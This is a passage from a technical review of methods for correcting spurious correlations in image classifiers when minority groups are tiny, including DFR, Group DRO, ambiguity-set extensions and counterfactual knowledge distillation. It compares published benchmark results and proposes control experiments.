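| Part of validation set | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds WGA | Blond men | CelebA WGA |
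|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 87.8% | 9 | 87.3% |
| 10% | 13 | 88.2% | 18 | 87.6% |
| 20% | 27 | 90.4% | 36 | 89.6% |

Using half the validation set, with about 67 waterbirds on land and 91 blond men, gave 90.9% and 88.5%. Cutting the smallest group to fewer than ten examples therefore lowered accuracy by about three points on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. This is the most encouraging evidence for last-layer retraining with a handful of examples, but it is hard to reconcile with the 73.6% that LaBonte and colleagues got from eight examples. Both experiments used pretrained ResNet-50s and unseen examples. The obvious difference is that Group DRO raises the weight of a small group when its loss is high, whereas class balancing leaves the background correlation in place.

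Regularisation also differed. At 5% of Waterbirds, Nguyen and colleagues raised the weight decay from the usual 0.0001 to 10 and cut the batch size to four so that a batch would not contain the same minority image several times. They kept no group-labelled validation data for the second stage and chose the model by its WGA on the retraining examples.

Their setting was still easier than having only eight minority examples in total. The base model was pretrained on ImageNet, and its later training data included 56 waterbirds on land or 1,387 blond men, depending on the dataset. The 5% sample of Waterbirds also contained about 23 landbirds on water, which break the correlation between bird type and background too.

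DFR can fail badly with even less data. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) gave it 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, which they count as five examples in total across all groups. Its WGA fell below ERM's, which they attribute to overfitting. But a random draw of five has a 56% chance of containing no waterbirds on land, so a missing group is just as plausible a cause.

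### Split proportions in CROIS

An experimenter without a separate balanced set has to take the retraining examples from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of training data held back for retraining the last layer and kept the ordinary validation set for choosing the model. The counts of waterbirds on land are approximate.

| Share held back | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
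|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | – | 88.9% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 6 | 83.5% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 17 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 28 | 89.5% | 88.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

The Waterbirds result at 5% is missing because the sample contained no examples from a minority group. A purely random split is a bad idea when a group has ten members, because it can leave the group out entirely. Splitting each group separately avoids this.

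Worst-group accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the share of data held back, since a larger share also leaves less data for learning the features. On Waterbirds, increasing the number of waterbirds on land from six to 17 added six points, and increasing it further to 28 added nothing. The result for six is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points over three runs. Other weight decay strengths gave accuracies between 85.8% and 86.4%.

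To test whether the majority examples in the retraining data matter, Nguyen and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest and retrained with Group DRO as before. This left 18 images per group on Waterbirds and 423 on CelebA. WGA went from 88.9% to 87.6% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 89.7% on CelebA. They conclude that the supply of minority examples is what matters. The ablation shows that extra majority examples add little, but it never varies the number of minority examples.

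How the last layer was fitted mattered more. In a separate comparison with 30% held back, ordinary training of the last layer on a balanced subsample gave a WGA of 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for reweighting the groups and 90.2% for Group DRO. The subsample method is the closest of the three to DFR, but DFR also averages over several draws. Group DRO on the whole network, using the same 30%, reached only 79.8%.

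Nguyen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much higher the loss of a linear last layer can be on new data than on its retraining data. The proof requires examples that played no part in training the features, which is a theoretical reason for the split. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ examples, the gap is at most

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{2B\,\lVert X_g\rVert_F}{n_g} + 3(\ln 2 + B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2G/\delta)}{2n_g}} \right\}$$

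with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $G$ is the number of groups, $X_g$ holds the group's features and $B$ limits the size of the weights. With four groups, eight examples in the smallest and 95% confidence, the second term is at least 1.17 whatever the value of $B$. Guessing between two classes has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing at this size.

### Why an imbalanced held-out set can help

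A result in LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 paper seemed to show that unseen data help even when they are no better balanced than the training data. They trained the base model on 95% of the training set and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with class balancing in both stages. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, WGA rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. WGA didn't change on Waterbirds and fell by three points on MultiNLI. They called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels, but they did not establish why it worked.

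Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class average. Majority groups dominate that average, so a last layer trained on these features would learn a biased boundary. Held-out features don't collapse, so retraining on them might produce a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more evenly.

To test this, they tracked

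$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\,\text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

during training. It compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between the $|\mathcal Y|$ class averages ($\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse), and it approaches zero under neural collapse. On all four benchmarks it dropped in the first few epochs and then levelled off well above zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other. The max-margin half of the hypothesis did no better, because retraining approaches that classifier far too slowly.

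This is consistent with the feature shift that Kirichenko and colleagues found. $\mathcal{NC}_1$ pools all the examples in a class, and waterbirds on land are only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, so their features could shift a long way without changing $\mathcal{NC}_1$ much.

Hill and colleagues instead favour group balance as the explanation. When neither stage used class balancing, retraining on held-out data with the same group proportions was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on every benchmark. They attribute the free lunch on CelebA and CivilComments to a weakened ERM baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes by upsampling, which harms ERM on exactly those two datasets, and retraining a linear layer on fixed features avoids that harm. A few combinations of balancing methods on these datasets still beat every version of ERM by at least one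 standard deviation, so group balance may not be the full explanation.

Last-layer retraining needs group labels, or some substitute for them, to benefit from unseen minority examples in held-out data. For a dataset with groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392, a random held-out part would have the same imbalance, and class balancing wouldn't correct it.

### Dividing ten minority examples

Suppose each minority group has ten examples and two go to validation, which is very few for choosing a model. The other eight can be used to train the base model, to retrain the last layer, or split equally between the two. Dividing the examples is not a problem for the majority groups, since holding back eight of 392 images hardly affects the base model.

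| Base training / retraining / validation | Correlation in base training | Minority examples for the last layer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 / 2 | 98% | 8 per group, reused | Reuse cost between nothing and 21 points of WGA, with at least 56 examples per group |
| 4 / 4 / 2 | 99% | 4 per group, unseen | 83.5% on Waterbirds with about 6 unseen waterbirds on land |
| 0 / 8 / 2 | 100% | 8 per group, unseen | 87.8% on Waterbirds with 7, but with minority examples in base training |

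With an **8/0/2** split, all eight examples can shape the features, but DFR then has to reuse them. The evidence that reuse often hurts comes from larger groups. Reuse may hurt at least as much with eight, because eight images should be easier to memorise than 56, but this is an inference. Stopping the base training early might help. On Waterbirds, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer of a base model saved at the start of training and reached a WGA of 85.2%, compared with 89.6% for one saved after about 130 epochs. Pretrained features are therefore usable long before training ends, but the experiment retrained the last layer on unseen examples, so it doesn't show that early stopping makes reuse safe. This split makes more sense for Group DRO on the whole network, which needs no separate retraining data.

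**4/4/2.** This split keeps four minority examples in base training and gives the last layer four unseen ones, but a balanced set of four groups then has only 16 examples. With 16 examples, the most predictive of 512 noise features would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the label by chance, compared with about 0.5 with 32. The nearest experiment retrained the last layer with about six waterbirds on land, but it had about 50 more in base training and 133 for validation, so its 83.5% is probably optimistic for this split. Four examples in base training probably don't improve the features much either, but none of these studies measured that.

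The **0/8/2** split gives the last layer eight unseen examples per group and trains the base model on data in which the shortcut is always right. There is good evidence that this does little harm to pretrained networks, since removing the minority groups from base training left DFR as good as or better than reuse on all four benchmarks. The split is riskier when the base model starts from random weights, because the model may not learn a difficult core feature at all, as happened with the cars and trucks in Dominoes.

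With a pretrained network, 0/8/2 is the best-supported choice for DFR, although no experiment here took a base model trained without minority examples and retrained its last layer on only eight examples per group. With random weights and a difficult core feature, the evidence doesn't favour any of the three.

Cross-fitting might avoid part of the dilemma, though none of these studies tried it. One could train two base models, each on a different four of the eight examples, then retrain each model's last layer on the four it hadn't seen and average the two models' predictions. Every example would then contribute to the features of one model and the last layer of the other. This would double the training compute, and each last layer would still have only four examples per minority group.

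## Was overfitting the reason for the weak corrections?

With eight training examples per minority group, DFR and Group DRO often gave only weak corrections. Over Delzer and Bender's eight subsampled datasets, DFR raised AGA by an average of 3.4 percentage points and Group DRO by 6.6. Overfitting explains only some of this. Delzer and Bender applied both methods to networks that had, in most cases, already memorised their minority images. This memorisation probably explains why DFR did almost nothing on some datasets. It doesn't explain why DFR worked on others, or why Group DRO often raised WGA by more than 30 points from the same networks.

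"Overfitting" can also mean several things here, and each explanation would produce different results.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The base model memorised the minority examples | Minority accuracy is high in training and low in testing before any correction, and a correction that reuses those images changes little |
| The correction overfitted them | The network changes to fit those images, but new images from the same groups gain little |
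| Eight examples do not represent the group | Results differ widely between draws of eight, even when the base model has not seen them |
| The features were missing or lay in earlier layers | Retraining the last layer fails even with plenty of balanced data |

### Loss saturation in an old last layer

If a classifier assigns probability $p$ to the true label, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit, the score that the network converts into a probability, has size $1-p$.

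| Probability of the true label | Loss | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new last layer with zero weights) | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At a probability of 0.999, the gradient is 500 times smaller than for a new last layer. In an invented example, suppose each step raises the logit of a training image by $1-p$ and that of a new image from the same group by half as much. The old last layer gives the training image a probability of 0.999 (a logit of 6.9) and wrongly gives the new image a logit of −2. The first step raises the new image's logit by only 0.0005, and later steps are even smaller, so it takes about 54,000 steps to reach zero, where the prediction changes. With a new last layer, both logits start at zero. After 100 steps, the training image's logit is about 4.6 and the new image's is 2.3, a probability of 91%.

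Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the existing last layer on 32 images, using gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and no regularisation. They report that DFR typically converged within a few epochs, but a stalled run would also look converged.

Kirichenko and colleagues instead discard the old layer and fit a new one with an L1 penalty. Fitting the new layer is a convex problem, so a solver that runs to convergence reaches the same minimum loss from any starting point. Without the penalty, the result depends on where training starts and stops.

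Memorisation harms DFR by causing both the stall and the shift in the features of reused examples. Fitting a new layer would avoid the stall but not the feature shift.

### Training accuracy and the effect of DFR

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of four datasets. The symmetric version has training groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392 images. The asymmetric version has groups of 200, 200, 392 and 8, so only one group is rare. In Squares, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the spurious feature is the background's brightness. In Smiling, the spurious feature is the opacity of a watermark added to photographs of faces. In Blond, the task is to classify hair colour, and the spurious feature is gender. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours, and the spurious feature is the hospital's colour tint. Follicles is the unaltered medical dataset, with 93 images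 in its smallest training group.

The table gives WGA before and after correction, and the change in AGA in percentage points.

| Dataset | Training WGA before | Test WGA before | WGA, DFR | WGA, Group DRO | AGA change, DFR | AGA change, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | +1.0 | +10.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | +5.8 | +9.0 |
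| Smiling, symmetric | 12.5% | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | +6.2 | +5.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | −1.2 | +4.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 100% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 100% | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | +7.9 | +17.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100% | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | +6.4 | +5.6 |
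| Follicles | 49.4% | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | +10.2 | +6.7 |

Seven of the eight base models trained on subsampled data classified every minority training image correctly but did badly on new minority images, which is strong evidence of memorisation. It is less clear whether memorisation made DFR fail.

On symmetric Squares, asymmetric Smiling and both versions of Blond, DFR changed WGA by three points or less, as expected from saturation. On symmetric Squares, the decision boundary and the network's confidence also barely changed. But DFR raised WGA by 38 points on asymmetric Squares and by 14 and 18 points on the two versions of Camelyon17, where training WGA was also 100%.

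One possible reason is that accuracy is a poor measure of saturation. A network that gives every true label a probability of 0.6 has perfect accuracy and a gradient of 0.4. Delzer and Bender trained each base model for up to 300 epochs and kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, so some may have fitted their minority images without much confidence. They infer a negligible loss from perfect accuracy, but their tables don't give the loss.

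The base models may also have differed in how much they used the core feature. In the asymmetric datasets, a rule based only on the spurious feature is right for 74% of the images. The base model for asymmetric Squares reached 92.0% validation accuracy, so it must have used the brightness of the square for many images. The one for asymmetric Smiling reached only 77.5%, so it had apparently learned little about smiles that carried over to new faces. DFR worked on the Squares model but failed on the Smiling model, although both had perfect training accuracy.

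#### The base model that had not saturated

Delzer and Bender write that the base model already classified almost all of DFR's fine-tuning images correctly on every dataset except Follicles, where its accuracy was 81.6%. But their table of training accuracies includes another exception, symmetric Smiling, where the base model had a training WGA of 12.5%, or one image out of eight.

The network's overall training accuracy of 89.8% and training AGA of 55.0% imply that it classified two of the eight images in the other minority group correctly. DFR's 32 images had to include all 16 minority images, so the network misclassified at least 13 of the 32, and its accuracy on the set was at most 59%. The error could be in the table, which contains at least one mistake. It gives a validation WGA of 0.5% for asymmetric Camelyon17, which is impossible with groups of 50, 50, 98 and 2 images.

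If the table is right about Smiling, it supports the saturation explanation better than the text does. WGA rose from 7.3% to 34.1% on symmetric Smiling, where DFR had errors to learn from, but barely changed on asymmetric Smiling, where DFR had none.

AGA rose only from 51.3% to 57.5%, though, and a coin toss would score about 50% on both AGA and WGA. Since each minority group scored at least 34.1% after DFR, the two majority groups can't have averaged more than 81%. Much of the gain in WGA may therefore have come from the model relying less on the watermark, with only a small improvement in recognising smiles.

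DFR also did well on Follicles, the other unsaturated case, but there it had 93 images per group instead of eight. Delzer and Bender offer both the larger set and the lower starting accuracy as explanations, and we can't separate their effects with a single dataset.

### Group DRO on a network that already fits its data

Delzer and Bender suspect that saturation also limited Group DRO, since they ran it on the same trained networks. The results support this explanation less. Group DRO raised WGA by more than 30 points on five of the seven datasets where training WGA was already 100%. On symmetric Smiling, where there were many training errors to correct, WGA fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

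Weight decay is a likely reason Group DRO could escape saturation. It shrinks the weights even when the loss gives no gradient, which lowers the network's confidence and makes the loss rise again. With the study's learning rate of 0.0001, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by about 0.01% if no gradient opposes it. With batches of 128 images, 500 epochs would take 3,500 steps and shrink the weight by 30%. Shrinking the last layer that much would lower a logit of 6.9 to 4.9 and raise the gradient from 0.001 to about 0.008.

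This process is slow, which fits Delzer and Bender's report that Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs. DFR had no weight decay and ran for only a few epochs. Saturation could therefore have stopped DFR and only delayed Group DRO, although the study doesn't test this.

The Squares results are also some evidence that Group DRO overfitted. On the symmetric version, it corrected about half of the minority images in the test set, but the decision boundary became irregular and the network lost accuracy on the majority groups. The ideal boundary for Squares is a straight line, so the irregular shape can't come from the task, but it is what we would see if the boundary bent around individual training images. On this dataset, DFR seems to have failed because it changed the network too little, while Group DRO's changes only partly carried over to new images.

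The drop on symmetric Smiling may be due to chance in model selection. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's decision. Only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one minority group and 58% of those it placed in the other belonged there, yet Group DRO's WGA was 40.8% with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones. There is no obvious reason why wrong labels would produce a better correction. With two validation images per minority group, chance could easily have determined which epoch's model Delzer and Bender kept.

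### Were the core features missing?

All the base models trained from random weights on few images (1,205 for Follicles and 800 for each other dataset), so they could have lacked usable core features. Another method in the same study, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), provides a partial test of this. CFKD generates altered versions of the images, has a teacher check their labels, and adds the ones that reveal the network's errors to the training data. Delzer and Bender then fine-tuned only the last layer of the same base models on this larger dataset.

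| Dataset | WGA, DFR | WGA, CFKD |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.5% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 41.8% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 23.0% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5% | 36.2% |

Missing features therefore can't explain DFR's two clearest failures, on symmetric Squares and asymmetric Smiling. With the features unchanged, the last layer could reach a WGA above 80% on both. This result shows what the frozen features could support, but it isn't a fair comparison of the methods, because CFKD's teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

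CFKD's 88.3% on symmetric Squares also counts against an explanation that Delzer and Bender give for DFR's poor results on simple datasets. They suggest that the network may separate simple features such as brightness better in its earlier layers, where DFR can't reach them. Some evidence from Squares supports this. SpRAy separated dark and bright backgrounds more clearly at an intermediate layer than at the layer before the classifier, and P-ClArC, which removes the direction in the network's features that encodes the spurious feature, worked best when applied after the very first layer. Earlier layers may well be a better place to intervene, but CFKD's result shows that the last layer was sufficient on symmetric Squares.

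Delzer and Bender also attribute Group DRO's advantage over DFR to the fact that it updates every layer. That may be true, but Group DRO also used weight decay, all 800 images, group weights and far more epochs. Training only the last layer with Group DRO would separate the effect of updating the other layers from the effects of these other differences.

On Blond, the features could still be limiting performance. CFKD did better than DFR there, but its WGA was only 52.1% and 67.9%, which could be due to weak features or poor generated images. CFKD's performance isn't a reliable upper bound either, since it did worse than DFR on asymmetric Camelyon17.

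In a related study, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tried pretrained features on Camelyon17. They used UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images, with 1,000 images and the same strength of correlation. The table shows AGA.

| Network | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
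| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, only a linear layer trained | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

Pretraining raised the uncorrected score by about 13 to 15 points, but the best DFR result was less than two points above the DFR result for the small network trained from random weights. Random initialisation therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for DFR's limits on this dataset. When Bender and colleagues kept UNI's features fixed, base training could not overfit the features to the minority images, yet DFR still gained only three points. The linear layer could still have fitted those images before DFR began, so this result doesn't rule out saturation.

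### How much depends on the eight images

Eight images can be enough for a simple dataset. Apart from noise, images in Squares vary only in two brightness values and the horizontal and vertical position of the square. P-ClArC had the same minority training images as DFR and reached an AGA of 78.6% on the symmetric version, compared with 52.1% for DFR, so the eight images per group contained useful information that DFR did not use. Photographs of blond men vary in age, pose, lighting and hairstyle, and eight of them can't cover all of that, so a lack of representative examples is a much more plausible explanation on Blond.

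The 2026 study doesn't measure how much its results depend on which eight images it drew, but comparing it with the 2025 paper gives a hint. The AGA in the two papers matches on all four symmetric datasets, both without correction and with Group DRO, but the DFR results mostly don't match.

| Symmetric dataset | Uncorrected AGA, both papers | DFR, 2025 | DFR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
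| Smiling | 51.3% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 77.5% | 73.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 71.9% | 63.2% |

The identical uncorrected scores suggest that both papers used the same base models, and probably the same minority images. Their DFR scores still differed by more than four points on three of the four datasets. The 2025 paper doesn't give its DFR settings, so the cause could be different majority images, a different way of fitting the last layer, or the choice of epoch.

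On Camelyon17, the difference between the papers' DFR results is large enough to change how the two methods compare. Group DRO reached 72.6% in both papers, but its lead over DFR was only 0.7 points in 2025 and 9.4 points in 2026. On Blond, DFR gained 4.8 points in 2025 and 0.4 in 2026. If both runs started from the same network, that network's saturation can't by itself explain why DFR gained so little in 2026.

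Bender and colleagues also varied the number of training images for Squares and Smiling while keeping the correlation fixed. Most comparisons don't separate these two factors. DFR failed with few images and improved as the number grew. But the base models also improved with more data, so the experiment doesn't show whether DFR needed more examples or better features.

### Controls that would decide

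Three experiments that use one base model and change one thing at a time would separate most of the explanations. Each would start from the study's version of DFR, which fine-tunes the old last layer on reused images.

| Last layer | Balanced examples | What an improvement over the previous row would show |
|---|---|---|
| Old, fine-tuned | 8 per group, reused | (starting point) |
| New, with an L1 penalty | 8 per group, reused | Fine-tuning the old layer without a penalty held DFR back |
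| New, with an L1 penalty | 8 per group, held out | Memorised features misled the last layer |
| New, with an L1 penalty | Several hundred per group, held out | Eight examples were too few |

If the last experiment still gave a low WGA, the core features would be missing or in a form that a linear layer can't use. There is enough data for this test, since a researcher can generate any number of Squares images and CelebA's standard training set has over a thousand blond men. Recording each group's loss before correction would be even simpler and would show directly which base models had saturated.

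Group DRO needs a separate control that starts from random weights, because it normally trains the network from the start, when every example still has a large gradient. If this control did much better than Group DRO after ERM, the trained starting point would have been the problem. If it did equally badly, the more likely causes would be overfitting during Group DRO or too few examples. Repeating all these experiments with pretrained networks would show how much the random initialisation mattered.

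Each comparison also needs several draws of the eight images. Reused examples require a new base model for every draw, because the eight images are part of its training data. If the examples are held out instead, all the draws can share one base model, so the spread in WGA would mostly reflect the choice of images. Ten draws would be feasible, since Delzer and Bender report that even their longest Group DRO runs took less than two hours. Ten draws for all eight subsampled datasets would therefore take less than 160 hours of Group DRO training.

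## Do methods designed for scarce minority data do better?

With eight training examples per minority group, several other methods did better than DFR and Group DRO, but the most successful one relied on a network trained on balanced data. The table gives the mean gain over the uncorrected base models in percentage points, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results for each of their eight subsampled datasets.

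| Method | Mean AGA gain | Smallest and largest AGA gain | Mean WGA gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 3.4 | −1.2 and 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Group DRO | 6.6 | 0.3 and 17.3 | 27.0 |
| P-ClArC | 11.4 | 0.9 and 27.5 | 26.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.2 | −0.3 and 28.5 | 40.7 |
| CFKD | 20.4 | 0.0 and 43.4 | 44.0 |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC act on the direction inside the network that encodes the spurious feature, while CFKD adds generated images. Delzer and Bender didn't test recent extensions of Group DRO, which change how much the method relies on a small sample.

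### Allowing for variation within a group

Group DRO treats the eight images of a group as if they described the whole group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, instead minimise the loss on the worst distribution within a certain distance of each group's sample. The distance is measured between the features $z_i$ that enter the last layer, and no example may move further than a radius $\epsilon_g$ or change its label. In practice they minimise an upper bound on that worst-case loss:

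$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ \max_{\lVert z' - z_i\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', y_i), \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Each training step draws a random group and an example from it. The algorithm moves the example's features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved further than $\epsilon_g$. It then updates the group weight and the network as in Group DRO, using the loss at the moved point.

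This has an advantage over a larger group weight once the network fits its training data. In a linear last layer with two classes, moving the features by $\epsilon_g$ can lower an example's margin $m$ by up to $\epsilon_g \lVert w \rVert$, so the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon_g \lVert w \rVert)}\right)$$

A group weight lowers the margin by a fixed amount, which matters less as the margins grow, but the reduction here grows with the last layer's weights. If the features are fixed, the final boundary therefore still depends on the radii and tends to lie further from the examples of small groups. Training the whole network could partly cancel this effect by making all the features larger, though weight decay would work against that.

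The radius depends less on group size than it appears to from the formula. Jo and colleagues tried eight values of $\epsilon$, each a constant times the square root of the smallest group's size, so that group's radius lies between 0.05 and 0.38 whether it has 56 examples or 8. The formula only determines how much smaller the other groups' radii are. With groups of 8 and 392 examples, the larger group's radius is a seventh of the smaller group's.

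To choose $\epsilon$ without data from the shifted test set, they used t-SNE, which places examples with similar features close together, to arrange each group's training examples along a line. They held out the first and last fifths of the line in turn and picked the $\epsilon$ with the best minority accuracy. Among waterbirds on land, one end of the line had mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones. A fifth of eight images is one or two, so this procedure would be very noisy with a handful of examples.

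#### Tests with shifted minority groups

Jo and colleagues changed the benchmarks so that the minority group looks different in testing than in training. In shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl (such as mallards) in training and all seabirds (such as gulls) in testing. In shifted CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing. They compared their method with Group DRO, with DFR on reused training data, and with PDE (progressive data expansion), which starts training on a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest. The table gives WGA, averaged over three runs.

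| Method | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, standard | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR, reused data | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical sets | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE had the best score on CelebA before the shift but lost 34.7 points under it, although its shifted result has a standard deviation of 11.2 points. On Waterbirds, it lost only about six points. The hierarchical method lost 18 points on CelebA, so it only reduced the loss from the shift.

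Group DRO and the hierarchical method, the two methods that improved on shifted Waterbirds, did so because Jo and colleagues had corrected the labels of three landbird species that the standard dataset counts as waterbirds. With the same correction and no shift, the two methods reached 94.1% and 95.1%, so the shift lowered their scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points, respectively.

Without a shift, the new method was at most about one point better than Group DRO, so nearly all of its advantage appears when the training sample misrepresents the group. This could easily happen with eight examples, which might all be waterfowl by chance. But the CelebA test removed only the men with glasses from a group of 1,387 blond men, most of whom wear none, so the network still trained on many blond men. All the networks were also pretrained on ImageNet. The results are good evidence that the method helps when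 a minority group's examples lack variety, but only indirect evidence that it helps when there are very few of them.

#### A penalty instead of a radius

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, start from almost the same objective, with a ball of distributions around each group's sample. They move the input itself instead of the features, and replace the fixed radius with a price for moving. For each training example $(x, y)$, the algorithm looks for the point that maximises

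$$\ell(\theta; x', y') - \gamma\, c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)$$

where $c$ is the distance moved and $\gamma$ the price. A large $\gamma$ keeps the points close to the data and gives something close to ordinary Group DRO. Since $\gamma$ is the same for every group, a group of eight gets no extra allowance for being small.

The experiment used the Adult dataset of 47,621 people, and the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The six groups were defined by race and income. Education levels were made equally common in the training data but kept their natural proportions in the test data. Over ten runs, mean worst-group accuracy was 8.2% for ERM, 56.1% for Group DRO and 61.3% for the new method. The new method's five-point gain over Group DRO is comparable to the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 6.1 points.

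In a second test, Konti and colleagues varied the proportion of people with more education from 10% to 90%. Group DRO's WGA was then around 40% to 45%, and the new method's was 60% to 63%. They report each method's results at its best $\gamma$ here, which favours any method that has one to tune, but the results hardly changed between values. In the first test the best $\gamma$ was 0.0001, a penalty so small that the number and size of the gradient steps probably limited the movement more than $\gamma$ did.

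The smallest group in the whole dataset had 501 people, so these experiments don't show how either extension performs with ten examples. Both would surround each of the eight photographs with small variations, which could smooth an irregular boundary like the one Group DRO produced on Squares. They seem less likely to help on Blond, where new faces differ from the eight training images in many ways at once.

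### Generating more minority examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) tries to fill the minority groups. A *counterfactual* is an image edited just enough to change the model's answer. Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In Delzer and Bender's version, it works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the same biased images as the base model.
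2. Edit each training and validation image until the base model switches to the other class. Make four edited versions of each image.
3. Have a teacher, either a person or another network, decide which class each edited image shows.
4. If the teacher still sees the original class, add the image to the dataset with its original label. Otherwise discard it.
5. Fine-tune the last layer on the enlarged dataset for up to 20 epochs.

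If the base model relies on a watermark, the easiest way to make it predict "smiling" for a photograph of a serious face with a faint watermark is to darken the watermark and leave the mouth alone. The teacher still labels the face as serious, so the edited image joins the minority group of serious faces with dark watermarks. A majority group of 392 images can add up to 1,568 images to a minority group of eight in this way. If the edit changes the mouth instead, the base model has used the core feature, and the new image would usually join a group that is already large.

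CFKD needs no group labels, because the base model's errors determine which images to add. It can also work when a minority group is empty. Bender and colleagues found that it remained effective on Squares and Smiling at 100% correlation, where DFR has no minority examples from which to build a balanced set.

#### What the gains depend on

CFKD had the highest AGA of the five methods on six of the nine datasets, including Follicles. It gained 43.4 points on symmetric Squares and between 23 and 28 points each on asymmetric Squares, symmetric Camelyon17 and both versions of Smiling. It gained 6.4 and 11.0 points on the two versions of Blond, where no other method gained more than 2.5.

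On asymmetric Camelyon17, AGA stayed at 75.4% and WGA fell by about six points. Delzer and Bender found nothing obviously wrong in the edited images. Some edits changed the cells and others the colour, as they should. But without a pathologist they couldn't tell whether the teacher had labelled the edits correctly, and trying several other settings didn't solve the problem. The method's failure on a realistic dataset, with no visible cause, is a serious weakness for medical use.

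The results also depend heavily on the editing tool. Delzer and Bender used Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the base model. SCE passes these gradients through the diffusion model so that the edits look like real images instead of noise. It changes one feature at a time and avoids features it has already changed, so the four versions of an image differ. Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older tools and measured AGA on the symmetric datasets.

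| Images added by | Squares | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 51.1% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Random diffusion edits, no teacher | 54.9% | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| CFKD with ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |
| CFKD with DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| CFKD with FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| CFKD with SCE | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

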